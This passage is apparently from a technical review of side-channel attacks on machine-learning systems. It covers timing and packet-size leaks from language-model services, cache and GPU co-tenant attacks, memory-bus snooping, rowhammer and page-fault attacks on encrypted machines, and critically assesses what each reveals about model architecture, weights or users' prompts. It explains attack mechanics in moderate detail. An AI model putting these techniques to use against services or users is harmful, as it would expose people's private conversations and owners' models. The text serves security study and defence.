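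That answers one yes-or-no question about the architecture. A would-be copier still doesn't know the number of layers, their width or any weights.

The cached embeddings also differed from the uncached ones by about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ per coordinate. Gu and colleagues suspect that the cache, which is part of the serving system, stores numbers at lower precision. They could tell from response times which embeddings were cached, but the difference itself was in the official output.

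### Speculative decoding

Large models generate text slowly because each token depends on the ones before it. Checking a proposed sequence is much faster because a transformer can score all its tokens at once. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, keeping those before the first one it rejects and continuing from there. Easy text is generated faster because more of the small model's proposals are correct.

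In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) first used response times to learn about OpenAI's serving system. They sent GPT-4 easy requests, such as counting to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program, and timed the first 100 tokens. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was about 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on easy requests. OpenAI had evidently introduced some shortcut that depends on the text, but the timings did not show which one, and they gave no information about GPT-4's weights.

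The other experiments targeted users. An observer who had recorded 250 examples of each of two prompts could tell with 94.7% accuracy which one a user had sent to GPT-3.5. On the ChatGPT website, an observer could use timing and packet sizes together to distinguish medical from programming questions about 80% of the time. With GPT-4, the observer could identify the language of a reply 49% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten languages.

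These attacks can stop working when the provider changes its system. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and reused them for a month. Accuracy on Claude stayed high, but on GPT-3.5 it eventually dropped to no better than guessing.

A more powerful attacker can add text to a user's prompt but can't see the reply, for example by running an app that passes the prompt to a language model. Carlini and Nasr looked for questions that only the large model could answer correctly about a secret in the prompt. In one test, the small model always answered "no" when asked whether a secret number began with a certain digit. If the true answer was "yes", the large model rejected the draft and the next token came late. The delay revealed the answer 97% of the time on an open-source system the researchers ran themselves. The attack exploits the difference in ability between the two models to extract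 the user's secret rather than a model.

### Packet sizes

Timing is often noisier than packet size. When the large model accepts several draft tokens, many servers send them together, so packet size roughly indicates how many were accepted. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) compared the two signals on a server more than 1,500 miles from the user. The task was to identify which of 50 known medical questions the user had asked, so random guessing would score 2%. Packet sizes gave 77.6% accuracy and arrival times 14.4%. Under simulated heavy load, accuracy from arrival times fell to 6.4%, while packet sizes were unaffected.

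The first figure fell to 24% when the model's replies were more random. In separate tests on three other speculative-decoding systems, where the attacker had only approximate versions of the questions, the best accuracy ranged from about 19% to 40%.

Wei and colleagues also showed how a customer could extract data from a system that uses REST, a form of speculative decoding that takes its draft tokens from a store of text. If several tokens arrive together, the customer knows that this sequence is in the store. By prompting the model to continue sequences they had already found, the researchers extracted about 200,000 sequences in three hours. This leak could be serious because the store might contain confidential company documents, but the store is separate from the model's weights.

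Packet sizes can leak information even without speculative decoding. If a service sends one token per packet, the packet's size reveals the token's length. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%.

In Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify only the topic of each conversation. They collected encrypted traffic from 28 models while asking 100 questions about the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, and up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, holding back a fifth of the questions on that topic for testing. Each classifier's score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards finding those conversations without raising false alarms. A perfect classifier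 scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% here.

The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. For Mistral Large, packet sizes alone gave a perfect score, while timing alone gave at most 64%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, and for that model timing scored 83% and packet sizes 79%. Anyone watching the traffic can estimate how many tokens are sent at a time, which is a minor detail of the serving system. The classifiers identified only what users were discussing.

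McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. They estimated that for 17 models, an attacker could find 5–20% of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms. The data set is too small to establish that precision. Even if all 11,716 unrelated conversations had served as test data without one false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,900 at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce an average of 2.6 false alarms, compared with at most 0.2 correct detections, so precision would be about 7%. McDonald and Bar Or themselves recommend a conservative reading. All the published measurements predate the fixes that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed by November 2025.

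In follow-up work in 2026, researchers tried to identify which model was producing the traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that models answering the same prompt differ in packet rate, response duration and streaming pattern. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a large benchmark in which model identification reached 97.7% balanced accuracy, an average that gives each model equal weight.

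Such a fingerprint can only match traffic to a model that the observer has already profiled. If a company secretly builds its service on a model with public weights, a copier could use the fingerprint to identify that model and then download it, though the download would lack any changes the company made. If the model's weights are secret, the fingerprint identifies the model but doesn't help anyone copy it.

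### Estimating the number of layers

One line of work does aim at the model itself. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes NightVision, a method that sends long prompts, asks for very short answers and records the response times. In each layer, a standard transformer compares every token with the tokens before it, so this part of the work grows with the square of the prompt length $\ell$. With $L$ layers of width $d$, the response time is roughly

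$$T \approx \beta L d\,\ell^2 + \alpha,$$

where $\beta$ depends on the hardware and software. Constant network delay goes into $\alpha$, so it does not affect how steeply the time rises with $\ell^2$. This avoids one of the problems with comparing average response times.

The attacker estimates $\beta$ from reference models whose architecture is public. Suppose a reference model has 32 layers of width 4,096, and the target's time rises five times as steeply. The target's $Ld$ is then $5 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 = 655{,}360$. If the attacker separately estimates the width at 8,192, the target must have 80 layers. By a common rule of thumb, a transformer has about $12Ld^2$ weights, which is about 64 billion here.

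The calculation requires $\beta$ to be the same for both models, or a correction for the difference. If the provider splits the target across more chips than the reference model, the target will run faster and seem to have fewer layers. NightVision treats models on the same platform and models on different platforms as separate cases, but a customer can't inspect a commercial provider's hardware. The formula also fails for models that don't compare every pair of tokens.

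A competitor could learn something about the model's design and cost from a correct estimate of its depth, but the estimate would be of little use for copying the model. Knowing which of 128 possible depths is correct provides 7 bits, a tiny fraction of the information in the weights. The attacker would still have to recover the weights through queries or train a substitute, and might not need the exact depth for either.

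Most timing research is not aimed at copying models. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks, divides side-channel attacks on chatbots into those based on generation time, cache timing and packet length, and discusses all three as threats to users' private information.

### Whether the clock counts as an output

A customer who times responses may send only ordinary queries. The extraction experiment of Chandrasekaran and colleagues gives the attacker $y = f(x)$ and no timing information, so under that definition the customer has gone beyond the query-only threat model. But every real service takes time to answer, and any customer can measure that time. The output could equally be defined as the answer together with its arrival time, which would make the customer a query-only attacker again.

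Some providers report the server's processing time in their responses, so an attacker doesn't have to measure it. Gu and colleagues could read these times from more than half of the services they tested, often in undocumented fields.

Either definition works if the analysis uses it consistently, but the lower bounds on queries assume the first. A network observer falls outside the query-only model under both definitions, because the observer gets information from other people's traffic.

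## Shared caches and graphics processors

A remote customer can measure one response time per answer, or one per token if the answer streams. A co-tenant, whose program runs on the same processor as the model, can take thousands of measurements while the model computes a single answer. The operating system stops the co-tenant from reading the model's memory, but the two programs still share parts of the hardware, including a cache.

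A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data and program code. Fetching something from main memory takes much longer, so a program that times one of its own reads can tell whether the cache already held the item. On a typical processor, each core has small caches of its own and all the cores share a larger last-level cache. Attackers use it in two main ways:

- Flush+Reload requires shared memory. Operating systems often keep a single copy of a software library for all the programs that use it. The attacker removes a piece of that library's code from the cache, waits, and reads it again. A fast read means that somebody else used the code in the meantime.
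- Prime+Probe works without shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with data, waits, and reads the data again. A slow read means that another program has pushed some of it out.

### From cache activity to layer sizes

Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, used these techniques to find the sizes of a network's layers. Fully connected and convolutional layers spend most of their time multiplying matrices, a job that frameworks hand to an optimised routine known as GEMM (generalized matrix multiply). A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, or filters, across an image. In software this usually becomes the product of an $m \times k$ matrix and a $k \times n$ matrix, where

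- $m$ is the number of positions in the output image,
- $k = c\,w^2$, for filters of width $w$ on an input with $c$ channels,
- $n$ is the number of filters.

The number of channels $c$ equals the number of filters in the previous layer. An attacker who learns $m$, $k$ and $n$ for each product can therefore work out the layers in order.

Large matrices don't fit in the cache, so the routine cuts them into blocks and works through the blocks in three nested loops. With block sizes $P$, $Q$ and $R$, the loops make $\lceil m/P \rceil$, $\lceil k/Q \rceil$ and $\lceil n/R \rceil$ passes. OpenBLAS, the library in the main experiment, is open source, so its block sizes are public. The attacker watches for the code that copies blocks into place and the code that multiplies them, and the order in which they run shows how many passes each loop makes.

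The number of passes gives only a range. With blocks of 8, for example, any size from 33 to 40 takes five passes. The length of the last pass narrows this down, because OpenBLAS divides whatever is left equally between the last two passes. If a loop makes $N$ passes over blocks of size $b$, and the last pass takes a fraction $r$ of the time of a full one, then

$$\text{size} = (N-2)\,b + 2rb.$$

Suppose all three block sizes are 8 (real ones are much larger) and the attacker observes the following:

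| Dimension | Passes | Last pass compared with a full one | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | 5 | 0.75 | 3 × 8 + 2 × 6 = 36 |
| $k$ | 3 | 0.625 | 1 × 8 + 2 × 5 = 18 |
| $n$ | 3 | 0.75 | 1 × 8 + 2 × 6 = 20 |

If the previous layer had two filters, then $w^2 = 18/2 = 9$ and the filters are 3 by 3. The layer has 20 of them and produces a 6-by-6 output. It must contain $18 \times 20 = 360$ weights, but the attacker doesn't know the value of a single one. (For $n$, Yan and colleagues counted smaller sub-blocks instead of timing the last pass, which made $n$ the most accurate of the three.)

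The method fails when a dimension is less than twice the block size, because there is no full pass to compare with. The attacker then gets only a range, but can often use the rest of the network to narrow it. In one layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the measurements put $m$ between 524 and 1,536. The layer before had an $m$ of about 3,072. Networks shrink an image by a whole number in each direction, so the ratio between the two values must be a perfect square. Only a ratio of 4 fits the range, which gives an estimate of 768, compared with a true value of 784.

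Timing also helps show how the layers connect. ResNet-50 has shortcuts that carry one layer's output past several others and add it to a later result. The addition causes an unusually long pause between two matrix products.

### What the reduction to 16 means

The headline result concerns VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers. Yan and colleagues allowed 32 possible filter counts and 11 filter widths for each convolutional layer, and 6 sizes for each fully connected one. That makes

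$$(32 \times 11)^{13} \times 6^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{35}$$

candidate architectures, and the cache attack left 16. The attack can't tell a pooling layer, which shrinks the image, from a filter that moves in larger steps. Four ambiguities of this kind would account for all 16 candidates. For ResNet-50, the number fell from more than $10^{46}$ to 512.

Narrowing $3 \times 10^{35}$ candidates to 16 gives the attacker about 114 bits of information. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, or about 4.4 billion bits at 32 bits per weight, so the attacker would still have to train a substitute model.

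The starting figure also exaggerates the practical gain. VGG-16 is a published design, and an attacker who knew the field would have tried it early. For their count, Yan and colleagues rounded filter counts to the nearest multiple of 64 and assumed all filters were square. Those assumptions might not hold for an unpublished architecture, where the attack would be more useful.

The attacker must also run on the same chip as the model and know which matrix library it uses. The reduction to 16 came from Flush+Reload, so it also required shared code pages. Yan and colleagues tried Prime+Probe on matrix multiplication and found it just as accurate, but they used Flush+Reload for the complete networks. Both programs ran under one operating system on a four-core workstation, a much easier setting than a busy cloud server.

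### Counting calls to the framework

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepRecon, an attack that monitors a higher level of the software. TensorFlow, a popular deep-learning framework, has a separate function for each type of layer. DeepRecon uses Flush+Reload to detect each call to these functions, which gives the attacker a sequence of layers such as "convolution, activation, convolution, activation, pooling". The attacker sends no queries and waits for someone else to use the model.

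VGG-19 has 62 operations of the kinds the researchers monitored, and ResNet-50 has 173. The attacker's counts from a single run contained about one to three errors on average; the paper's text and table give different figures within this range. The researchers could correct the errors because they knew the standard building blocks of these networks. For example, each ResNet-50 block has three or four convolutional layers, so if a block seems to have two, the count must have missed at least one. A network without such a regular design would be harder to reconstruct.

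They also trained classifiers to recognise which of 13 known architectures was running. The best classifier made no mistakes on its test data, but the average accuracy was 90%, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect.

DeepRecon reveals the type and order of the layers but not their sizes, while Cache Telepathy reveals the sizes but detects layers such as pooling only indirectly. Cache Telepathy works only if the main processor does the matrix multiplication. Hong and colleagues argue that DeepRecon works even when a graphics processor does the arithmetic, because the main processor still has to call the framework's functions.

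An attacker who watches the model being trained can also learn from the calls how many layers the training updates. Many developers take a public network and retrain only the last few layers. An attacker who recognises and downloads the public version then knows which of its weights the developer left unchanged.

### Why the weights stay hidden

Hong and colleagues also tested whether their method could recover weights. They varied the inputs and weights and recorded which lines of code ran. The matrix multiplication ran the same lines each time, so they couldn't estimate the inputs or the weights.

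A cache attack reveals which addresses a program uses and when, but not what those addresses contain. That is enough to recover the key from a simple implementation of RSA, where the key decides which steps the program runs. In a dense layer, the program reads the weights in the same order, and each multiplication takes the same time, whatever their values. An attacker might detect when the program reads the 5,000th weight, but that doesn't reveal the weight's value. Sparse computation is an exception, because a program that skips zeros accesses different memory depending on where the zeros are.

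Hong and colleagues suggest that cache attacks that monitor program code generally cannot recover a model's weights. To get the weights, an attacker would need to read the victim's memory directly.

### A local model that leaks its inputs

How much computation a model does can still depend on its input. *Shape and Substance* examines this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. People sometimes run such models on their own computers to keep their pictures private. LLaVA-NeXT, one of the models studied, cuts each picture into tiles according to its shape and adds a small overview of the whole picture. A portrait picture gives three tiles and a square one gives five.

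On an Intel desktop, square pictures took about 110 seconds to process and portrait ones about 48. Any other program on the machine can detect a difference that large, and the timings identified the shape every time. Qwen2-VL, an independently developed model, showed a similar pattern.

The study also tests whether the processor's count of last-level cache misses (reads for which the data wasn't in the cache) can reveal what a picture shows. Among square pictures, random noise caused 16.9 billion misses on average and synthetic X-rays 17.9 billion. A classifier that used both time and cache misses sorted pictures into four categories with 84% accuracy. Two of the categories were portrait and two were square, so using time to tell the shapes apart and then guessing would have scored about 50%. All the pictures were computer-generated imitations of things like medical reports and technical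 drawings.

The evidence about content is weaker than the evidence about shape. On an AMD processor with a 64 MB cache instead of 30 MB, noise and X-rays caused the same number of cache misses. The study's explanation for the Intel result is that detailed pictures make the model's attention mechanism use more memory. That is doubtful because dense attention reads the same amount of memory whatever the pixels contain. The X-rays also took about 3% longer to process than the noise, so the runs may have differed in some other way, perhaps the length of the model's replies.

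### Layers on a graphics processor

Most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out each layer as one or more small programs called kernels. Different layers use the hardware differently. For example, a large convolution does a lot of arithmetic, while pooling mostly moves data. A co-tenant on the same GPU can detect these differences from delays in its own kernels, changes in free memory, or performance counters, which tally events such as memory reads to help programmers speed up their code. A record of these signals over time can show the sequence of layers.

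*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) was an early demonstration of side-channel leakage from graphics processors. According to a press release from UC Riverside (2018), the attacker classified traces from the performance counters to learn the neural network's structure, such as the number of neurons in a layer. The "internal parameters" mentioned in the paper's abstract are therefore part of the architecture. Nvidia told the researchers that it would let system administrators block ordinary users' access to the counters.

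The Leaky DNN attack exploits how some GPUs divide their time between programs. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, delays when the GPU switched programs revealed layer dimensions and other details of the model's architecture.

Blocking the counters gives only partial protection. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) point out that Nvidia's patch is optional and that major cloud companies let customers choose their own driver version. An attacker can install an older driver on a rented virtual machine and regain access to the counters, whichever driver the victim uses.

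### Servers with several GPUs

NVBleed concerns NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between the GPUs in a server. The attacker and the victim use different GPUs but share a link. The attacker can tell when the victim is using the link by repeatedly sending data across it and timing the transfers.

Zhang and colleagues tried to identify which of 18 programs was running. Eight were molecular simulations, and ten were neural networks being trained, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. Guessing would score about 6%.

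| GPUs the victim used on Google's cloud | Best score, timing only | Best score, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 89% | 89% |
| 8 | 73% | 85% |

The scores show that the link leaks information, but they are poor evidence that an attacker could copy a model this way. The attacker chose from a list of programs recorded in advance, and the researchers left the details of individual layers to future work. The networks were also training on small images of handwritten digits rather than answering customers' queries. The GPUs, Nvidia's P100 and V100, were several generations old by 2025.

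In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues split a rented four-GPU machine into two virtual machines. The counters in one responded to NVLink traffic in the other, even though the two virtual machines never communicated. This let the attacker identify which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing, with an F1 score of 89%. The researchers didn't test neural networks across virtual machines.

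### Partitions on a data-centre chip

Newer Nvidia chips can split one GPU into separate partitions for different customers, a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Nvidia advertises strong isolation between the partitions. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found a leak between partitions on the GH200, a data-centre chip that combines a main processor with a GPU.

The GH200 automatically moves frequently used pages of memory closer to the GPU. Nvidia's driver handles these moves for every partition. The attacker exploits this in three steps:

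1. The attacker reads a page of its own memory until the chip marks it for moving, by default after 256 reads.
2. The attacker measures how long the driver takes to move the page. The wait is longer if the driver is busy with another customer's program.
3. The attacker repeats this with new pages, which gives a series of delays that reflects the other program's dealings with the driver.

From these traces, a classifier identified which of 20 known language models was running with about 94% accuracy. A classifier trained on one cloud provider's machine and tested on another's, with a different driver version, was 72% accurate. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

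The paper calls this fingerprinting a model's architecture, but the attacker can recognise only a model profiled in advance, as with fingerprints of network traffic. The classifier in the cross-provider test relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, so it might reveal little about a service that loaded its model days earlier.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also used the same delays to estimate the combined length of a user's prompt and its reply, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested this with 20 prompts on one small model, which handled them one at a time.

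Nvidia acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It replied that the leak is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers answer that their attack doesn't need shared NVLink. "Coarse" is a fair description as far as copying a model is concerned, but the isolation between partitions is weaker than Nvidia's advertising suggests. Nazaraliyev and colleagues list four other papers that found leaks between partitions.

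### Noise, software changes and dedicated machines

Other programs' activity can hide the signal. A Flush+Reload attacker can tell that a function was called but not which program called it. When Hong and colleagues ran a tiny decoy network alongside ResNet-50, the average number of errors in the attacker's counts rose from 2.9 to at least 1,282. A server that runs several models with the same framework might cause similar confusion without any deliberate defence. Such interference doesn't defeat every attack, though. In *Shape and Substance*, keeping two more processor cores busy raised the number of cache misses but didn't change the gap between noise and X-ray images.

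The attacker's knowledge of the software can also go out of date. Cache Telepathy depends on a particular library's block sizes and loop order. When Yan and colleagues switched from OpenBLAS to Intel's closed-source MKL, they first had to find its block sizes by experiment. MKL also handles small matrices differently, which left 64 candidates instead of 16 for VGG-16, and 6,144 instead of 512 for ResNet-50. DeepRecon needs the locations of functions in the victim's exact version of TensorFlow, so an update can force the attacker to find them again.

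The attacker also has to get onto the right machine. Cache Telepathy, NVBleed and PAGE404 all assume that the attacker has already done so, and cite other research to show that it is possible. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite work by Zirui Neil Zhao and others, who placed their programs on the same machines as their targets in Google Cloud Run. If the provider gives a model its own machine, other customers can't run programs there. A model large enough to occupy every GPU in a server leaves none for other customers.

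## Memory traffic, encrypted memory and memory faults

Running a model on its own machine keeps other customers away from it, but not the people who operate or own the machine. They need side channels only if the model's owner encrypts the memory or sells the model inside a device that blocks access to its files. They can then monitor the connections between chips, cause memory faults, or use the operating system to track which parts of memory the model accesses.

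### Layer sizes from addresses

Many neural networks run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic these networks use. An accelerator rarely has room for a whole network, so it keeps the weights and each layer's results in separate memory chips and moves them over a bus. Encryption hides the contents, but the accelerator must still send the memory an address for each read or write, and an observer on the bus may be able to see those addresses.

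Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed how much those addresses reveal about a convolutional network. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the attack as follows:

1. The attacker looks for locations that the chip writes and then reads. They hold the output of one layer, which is the input of the next, so the switch from writing to reading marks a layer boundary.
2. The attacker sorts the data by how the chip uses it. The chip only reads the weights, reads the input at the start of a layer, and mostly writes the output.
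3. Each kind of data fills a continuous block of memory, so the range of addresses gives its size.
4. The attacker lists the layer shapes that fit these sizes and discards those that don't fit the layer's running time.

Suppose a layer takes a square image of width $W_1$ with $D_1$ channels, applies filters of width $F$, and produces an image of width $W_2$ with $D_2$ channels. The three sizes are then

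$$W_1^2 D_1, \qquad W_2^2 D_2, \qquad F^2 D_1 D_2.$$

These are three equations in five unknowns, so more than one shape can fit. The third convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, is an example:

| | Actual layer | Another shape that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 13 × 13, 256 channels | 26 × 26, 64 channels |
| Filters | 3 × 3 | 6 × 6 |
| Output | 13 × 13, 384 channels | 13 × 13, 384 channels |
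| Numbers in the input | 43,264 | 43,264 |
| Weights | 884,736 | 884,736 |
| Multiplications | 149.5 million | 149.5 million |

Running time doesn't distinguish the two versions, because both need the same number of multiplications. The attacker has to look at the neighbouring layers, since the previous layer's output must match this layer's input. For AlexNet as a whole, 24 candidates remained. Their accuracy after training ranged from about 47% to 59%, so a candidate chosen at random could be more than ten points less accurate than the best. Training each candidate briefly takes little compute and lets the attacker discard the worst.

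The study by Hua and colleagues is strong evidence about what memory addresses reveal, but weaker evidence about how easily an attacker could collect them. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), a paper on physical side channels, points out that the researchers took their measurements through a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit they had added to the chip themselves.

Some accelerators also reuse data on the chip to access memory less often, so memory traffic reflects layer size less directly. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) adapts the attack to these chips and assumes an attacker who can tap the bus. Different layers can still produce the same measurements, so the attack has to combine several clues to narrow down the candidates.

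### What skipped zeros reveal

Like cache activity, memory addresses reveal something about the values of the weights only if the hardware treats some values differently. A layer with ReLU often outputs many zeros, and some accelerators save time by not writing them to memory. An observer who counts the writes then knows how many outputs were positive.

Consider a neuron with one input $x$ and output $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$, where $w = 0.8$ and $b = -0.2$. If $x = 0$, the sum is negative and the chip writes nothing. A write appears once $0.8x - 0.2$ exceeds zero, which happens at $x = 0.25$. The attacker doesn't know $w$ or $b$, but can find this threshold $x^*$ by repeatedly halving the interval. At the threshold,

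$$wx^* + b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{b}{w} = -x^* = -0.25.$$

If the input is a pixel with 256 levels of brightness between 0 and 1, eight tries place the threshold between 63/255 and 64/255. The ratio must then lie between −0.247 and −0.251.

For a neuron with many inputs, the attacker repeats the search for each input while holding the others at zero. This gives the ratio of each weight to the neuron's bias, which determines all the weights up to a common factor. The attacker doesn't need that factor, the neuron's scale, to make a working copy.

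Sometimes no threshold falls within the allowed range. With $w = 0.1$ and $b = -0.2$, for example, the neuron would switch on at $x = 2$, which is above the maximum pixel value. The attacker can often get around this by holding a second pixel at a fixed value, which effectively changes the bias.

A query-only attacker has to find these thresholds, the critical points, from bends in the output. Memory traffic shows the switch directly, even if the service returns only a label. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Hua and colleagues recovered the ratios with high precision. But the attacker must be able to choose inputs and watch the bus, and the chip must skip zeros. *CSI Neural Network* describes this as a very specific target.

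Skipping calculations can also expose users' data. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) studied networks that skip calculations that are unimportant for a given input. They inferred the network's output, which may be private, from the resulting memory accesses. The attack does not help anyone copy the network.

### Reading the traffic to a graphics processor

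Where the traffic is unencrypted, the attacker can read the weights themselves. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) considered companies that install a secret model on a computer with a graphics processor and license the whole machine to a customer. The company may encrypt the disk and protect the model on the main processor, but the computer still has to send the weights to the graphics processor over PCIe, the standard connection for graphics cards. A customer with physical access can record this traffic with a protocol analyser.

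The traffic is easier to record than to interpret, because Nvidia doesn't document its command format. The researchers first ran models they knew and worked out which commands and GPU programs belonged to each type of layer. They then ran the target on a single image and recorded millions of packets, of which only 1–2% were useful. From these they obtained the layer types from the GPU programs, the layer sizes from the commands, and the weights from the transferred data.

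| Target | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% |
| VGG16 for CIFAR-10 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% |

The results were the same on three Nvidia cards, and each reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes. Zhu and colleagues report that the copies had the same weights as the originals. The equal accuracy in all nine cases is strong evidence for this, though not proof, since two different models could make the same number of mistakes on different images. The copies lacked dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training and do nothing afterwards.

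All three models were small. The analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction. A larger version of VGG16, with a file of about 500 MB, produced slightly more than that. Zhu and colleagues mention an analyser with 64 GB of storage and suggest recording bigger models in several parts, but they did not test this. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, so even the larger analyser could not record it all at once.

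Hermes is closer to theft of the weight file than to a side-channel attack, and encrypting the connection stops it. Graphics cards generally couldn't do this in 2020. Nvidia has since added confidential computing to its H100 data-centre chip, and *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) refers to encrypted transfers between the H100 and a protected main processor. Hardware that lacks such a feature or has it turned off is still vulnerable.

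### Data left behind in GPU memory

A graphics processor contains small areas of fast local memory that programs use in turn. If the hardware doesn't clear this memory between programs, each program can read data left by the previous one. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) tested for this with two programs. One filled local memory with known values, and the other repeatedly read the memory, without writing to it first, to check for those values.

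The attacker is a co-tenant who needs permission to run programs on the same graphics processor, but no equipment. *LeftoverLocals* applied the leak to language models and recovered their responses to other users. An attacker might also recover fragments of the weights, but would have to collect enough of them and work out where each belonged.

Earlier research had found similar leaks on Nvidia chips, some between virtual machines. Many graphics processors were still vulnerable in 2024. The remedy is to clear local memory before another program can use it, so a machine's exposure depends on whether it has received the manufacturer's fix.

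### Weight bits through memory faults

*DeepSteal* (2021) recovers part of the weights by causing errors in memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows. Repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect known as rowhammer.

*DeepSteal* uses rowhammer to read a victim's data, whereas attackers often use it to change data. Whether rowhammer flips a bit depends partly on the bits stored next to it. The attacker places its own data beside the victim's, triggers rowhammer, and checks which of its own bits have flipped. This gives clues about the neighbouring bits without reading the victim's memory directly. The attacker repeats this until it has recovered enough bits from each layer of the model.

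The second stage trains a substitute model that matches those bits as closely as possible. Suppose the original stores each weight as an 8-bit number from −128 to 127, and the attacker has learned that one weight starts with 010. That weight must lie between 64 and 95. During training, a penalty keeps the substitute's corresponding weight close to this range, while the rest of the training makes the substitute accurate. The first bits of a weight are much more useful than the last ones, which would leave possible values scattered across the whole range.

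The extracted model is an approximation, because training has to fill in everything the attacker didn't recover. The attacker needs to run a program on the machine that hosts the model, and that machine's memory must be prone to rowhammer. Updating the model's software can't fix this weakness, since the fault is in the memory chips. Encrypting the memory would help, because the neighbouring cells would then hold encrypted bits instead of the weights.

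### What encrypted memory leaves visible

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. Intel SGX protects part of a program this way. Intel TDX and AMD SEV protect a whole virtual machine, so a company can run its model on a rented server without letting the cloud provider read the weights.

The cloud provider still manages the server. Its software decides which parts of the physical memory the virtual machine gets and fetches data from the disk on its behalf. Jo and colleagues describe three things that the provider can observe as a result:

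- It sees each time the virtual machine needs more memory.
- It sees which parts of the disk the virtual machine reads.
- It can find out which pages of memory the virtual machine is using. A page is usually a block of 4 KiB, enough for 2,048 weights of 16 bits.

To monitor a page of memory, the provider temporarily blocks access to it. When the virtual machine next tries to use the page, it triggers a page fault, which pauses the machine and passes control to the provider's software. The software records which page it was and lets the machine continue. The provider learns that the model used the page, but not what the page contains.

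Unlike a cache attacker, the provider doesn't need to measure timing, because the fault either happens or it doesn't, but the resolution is coarse. As with caches, if a model uses all its weights for every token, its page accesses may reveal something about its layers but not the weights' values. Page accesses leak much more about a model that skips some of its weights.

### SparSEEty: prompts and responses from a protected machine

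Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network. It calculates the values of several thousand neurons from the current token, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and combines the results using a second set of weights. If a neuron's value is zero, its weights in the second set don't affect the output. PowerInfer, a system for running language models, saves time by not reading those weights.

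Jo and colleagues ran PowerInfer inside an Intel TDX virtual machine and showed that this shortcut exposes users' text. In Llama-2-7b, the second set has 4,096 weights per neuron. At two bytes each, they fill two whole pages (8 KiB), so a page fault on either page shows that a particular neuron is active.

The attacker first locates each neuron's weights by watching the virtual machine load the model from disk and seeing which memory pages the machine uses just afterwards. The attacker then monitors up to 100 neurons in the first layer and records which are active for each token.

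With $n$ neurons there are at most $2^n$ patterns. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens therefore needs at least 15 neurons, because $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. More are necessary in practice, because a neuron that is almost always off says little. If a neuron is active for a share $p$ of tokens, it provides at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information per token. This is 1 bit for $p = 0.5$ but only 0.11 bits for $p = 0.0148$, the lowest average among the models in the study. Jo and colleagues therefore chose the neurons that together gave the most information on a sample of Wikipedia text.

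To turn the patterns back into text, the attacker runs its own copy of the model, which predicts the next token from the text recovered so far. The attacker tries the predictions from most to least likely and accepts the first that produces the observed pattern. This resolves many cases in which several tokens have the same pattern.

The tests covered five models of about 7 or 8 billion weights, with 100 prompts from each of five data sets. Jo and colleagues measured success with BLEU, which compares short runs of words in two texts and gives 1 for a perfect match. With 100 neurons, every model scored above 0.95 on every data set. Most models needed only about 30 neurons for a near-perfect score, but OPT-6.7b, whose neurons are the least active, needed at least 80.

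Recovered text can have a high BLEU score and still contain an important mistake. In one example with 40 neurons, the attack recovered a question about "19 April 1984" almost perfectly but gave the year as 2001.

The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a user might not notice. When Jo and colleagues monitored every neuron in the first layer, the model slowed by 33% to 114%.

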